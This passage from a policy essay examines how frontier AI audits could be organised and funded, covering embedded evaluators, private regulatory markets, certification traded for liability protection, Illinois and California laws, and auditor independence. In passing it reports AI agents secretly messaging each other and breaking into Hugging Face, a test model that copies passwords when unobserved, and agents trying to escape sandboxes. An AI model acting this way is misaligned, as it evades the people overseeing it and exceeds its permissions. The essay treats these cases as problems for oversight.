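Developers have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could catch problems that a yearly audit would miss. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages in May and broke into Hugging Face in July, so an auditor who visited every January would have arrived months too early or too late. An evaluator there in May might have noticed the messages, but this would have helped only if she could get somebody to stop the tests.

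A company can drop these promises, and it is most likely to want to when an evaluator's findings could delay an important model. Anthropic has also drafted a federal AI safety bill, which would bind nobody unless Congress passed it. The Senate draft from September, which would let the federal government block unsafe models, would carry a much larger penalty than Illinois's fines if it ever became law.

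### Could private regulators compete?

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a more complete system. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company covered by the rules would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. Hadfield and Clark argue that officials lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Competition would reward private regulators that found cheaper or better methods, and the government could withdraw a licence from one that failed.

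Illinois and California have each adopted part of this idea. Illinois requires developers to buy an audit but doesn't license the auditors, while California will approve verifiers but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Neither state sets the outcome, such as a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, that Hadfield and Clark's system depends on.

Their system should work best where failures are frequent enough to measure. A government could set a maximum number of deaths per million miles for self-driving cars, then close a private regulator whose clients exceeded it. Catastrophes are too rare to judge regulators this way. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe among its clients to 0.5% a year, while a lenient one allows 1%. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one 90%. Officials would probably see two clean records,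 and developers would prefer the lenient regulator if its requirements were cheaper to meet.

Officials could test the private regulators by giving each one a model with a deliberately hidden fault, such as a habit of copying passwords when nobody seems to be watching, and seeing which regulators find it. This would be a decent test of skill, but it wouldn't show whether a regulator would report the same fault in a model built by its largest client.

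### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify frontier developers that chose to take part. In return, the developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to run a scam, the victims couldn't make the developer pay.

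Under this trade, the certifier's requirements replace damages as the developer's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a developer expects to pay $300 million a year in damages for misuse. A better scam filter would cost $20 million a year and reduce those damages by $60 million, so the developer buys it. Once the developer has a certificate, the filter saves it nothing in damages, so it will keep the filter only if the certifier insists or customers would otherwise leave.

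But the certifier could also require work that would never pay for itself in avoided damages. If the certifier required the developer to spend $200 million a year on stopping its models from helping people make biological weapons, the developer would still accept, because the protection is worth $300 million. So the trade could reduce the risk of extinction even though no one could sue over it.

The victims of smaller harms would pay for this, because they would lose up to $300 million a year in compensation. The certifier is also limited in what it can require, because certification is voluntary. If the requirements cost $350 million a year, the developer would turn down the certificate and risk being sued instead. A developer that faced few misuse claims would accept only requirements that cost very little. If courts became tougher on developers, protection from lawsuits would be worth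 more and the certifier could require more, so even Ball's system depends partly on the threat of damages.

A law could require the $200 million of work and leave victims' claims intact. That seems better if legislators can pass it, but developers would have much less reason to support it.

California came close to adopting a weaker form of the trade. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names the campaign group Fathom as the bill's source. Under an early version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sued a certified developer over an injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence in a case about harm from AI but doesn't settle it.

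If an audit counts only as relevant evidence, rather than creating a presumption in the developer's favor, the developer keeps more of its incentive to take care because it can still lose in court after a good audit. But it also has less reason to volunteer for one. Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million a year in damages. A presumption that halved this would make the audit certificate worth $20 million a year. If an audit that is merely relevant reduces the damages by 5%, the developer gains only $2 million and may not think that is worth letting outsiders examine its models.

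### Who pays for this work now?

Developers pay for most of the testing of their own models and also support some outside work. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An investigator that had to pay for its own computing might have read fewer of the agents' messages, and one that had upset OpenAI might not have received the credits.

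Philanthropy pays for much of the rest. METR relies mainly on donations, including about $17 million received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from wealthy donors. Anthropic's spending commitments due within 12 months, mostly for computing, are more than 4,000 times that amount. Because METR's donors don't need a financial return, it can study dangers that no customer would pay to prevent. But the donors could move their money to another cause next year.

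Governments also fund this work. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Neither this nor METR's grant is an annual budget, and both are too old to show what catastrophic-risk testing costs today. But they show that early funding for it came largely from donors and taxpayers, who were not trying to reduce their own liability.

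A government has more reason to pay than a private buyer because it represents many of the people who would benefit. If a $50 million testing programme reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million, each person would gain almost nothing and wouldn't pay for it. But if each life is valued at $1 million, the total expected benefit would be $8 billion. Even a country with 1% of the world's population would gain $80 million, so it could justify paying for the whole programme, although it would prefer other countries to share the cost.

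### An industry or a public service?

Private companies could earn good money from this work even without much of a private market for it. An Illinois law will give auditors regular customers, but those customers will buy audits to comply with the law, so their demand will last only as long as the law does.

The number of customers will also be small. Suppose ten developers qualify and each pays $5 million a year for its audit, making the market worth $50 million a year. If each specialist costs an audit firm $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would support about 125 specialists. This could make a big difference to a field with few qualified people, but the market would be far smaller than the British market for AI assurance, which is worth about £1 billion.

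Financial auditing shows that a legal requirement can sustain a large, profitable profession, since listed companies have to buy audits. But investors might demand audits even without the law, because they want to know whether a company's profits are real. By contrast, an investor who cares only about returns has little use for a report on the chance of extinction.

Audits for extinction risk are therefore closer to a public service that private firms supply, as builders do when a city hires them to repair a bridge. The builders can compete, make a profit and find better methods, but the city has to decide to repair the bridge and find the money. For AI, that money could come from taxpayers or from a levy on developers. A levy seems fairer because it would make the companies creating the danger pay some of its cost.

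### When the developer pays its own auditor

These auditors would have even more reason to please their clients than commercial certifiers do, because they would have only a few developers to work for. If an auditor has three clients that each pay $5 million a year, a harsh report could cost it a third of its revenue. A reputation for harshness could also make the lost client hard to replace.

Auditors may also hope to work for the developers they audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred them from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and ask the developer for a job a few days later.

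An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who hires the auditor can help a lot. Factories there had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and normally chose the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Under this system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

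The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Pollution is also easier to check than a developer's internal controls, because a second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney. But a second team could repeat some AI tests too, such as counting how often an agent tries to break out of a secure environment.

Illinois could copy much of this. The Act already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it, so the state could collect the audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself. In the example, an auditor that wrote a harsh report would keep its $5 million from that developer's audit and could expect another assignment the next year. The state would need officials who can recognise a good auditor and resist pressure from an industry that politicians may want to attract.

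Even a state-appointed auditor would depend on the developer for information. Under the Act, developers can make auditors review documents on the premises and restrict their note-taking, to protect trade secrets and security. Some of this is sensible, because a stolen copy of a model's weights could lead to a catastrophe. But an auditor who can't take notes may find it hard to compare what engineers told her in March with the records she reads in June.
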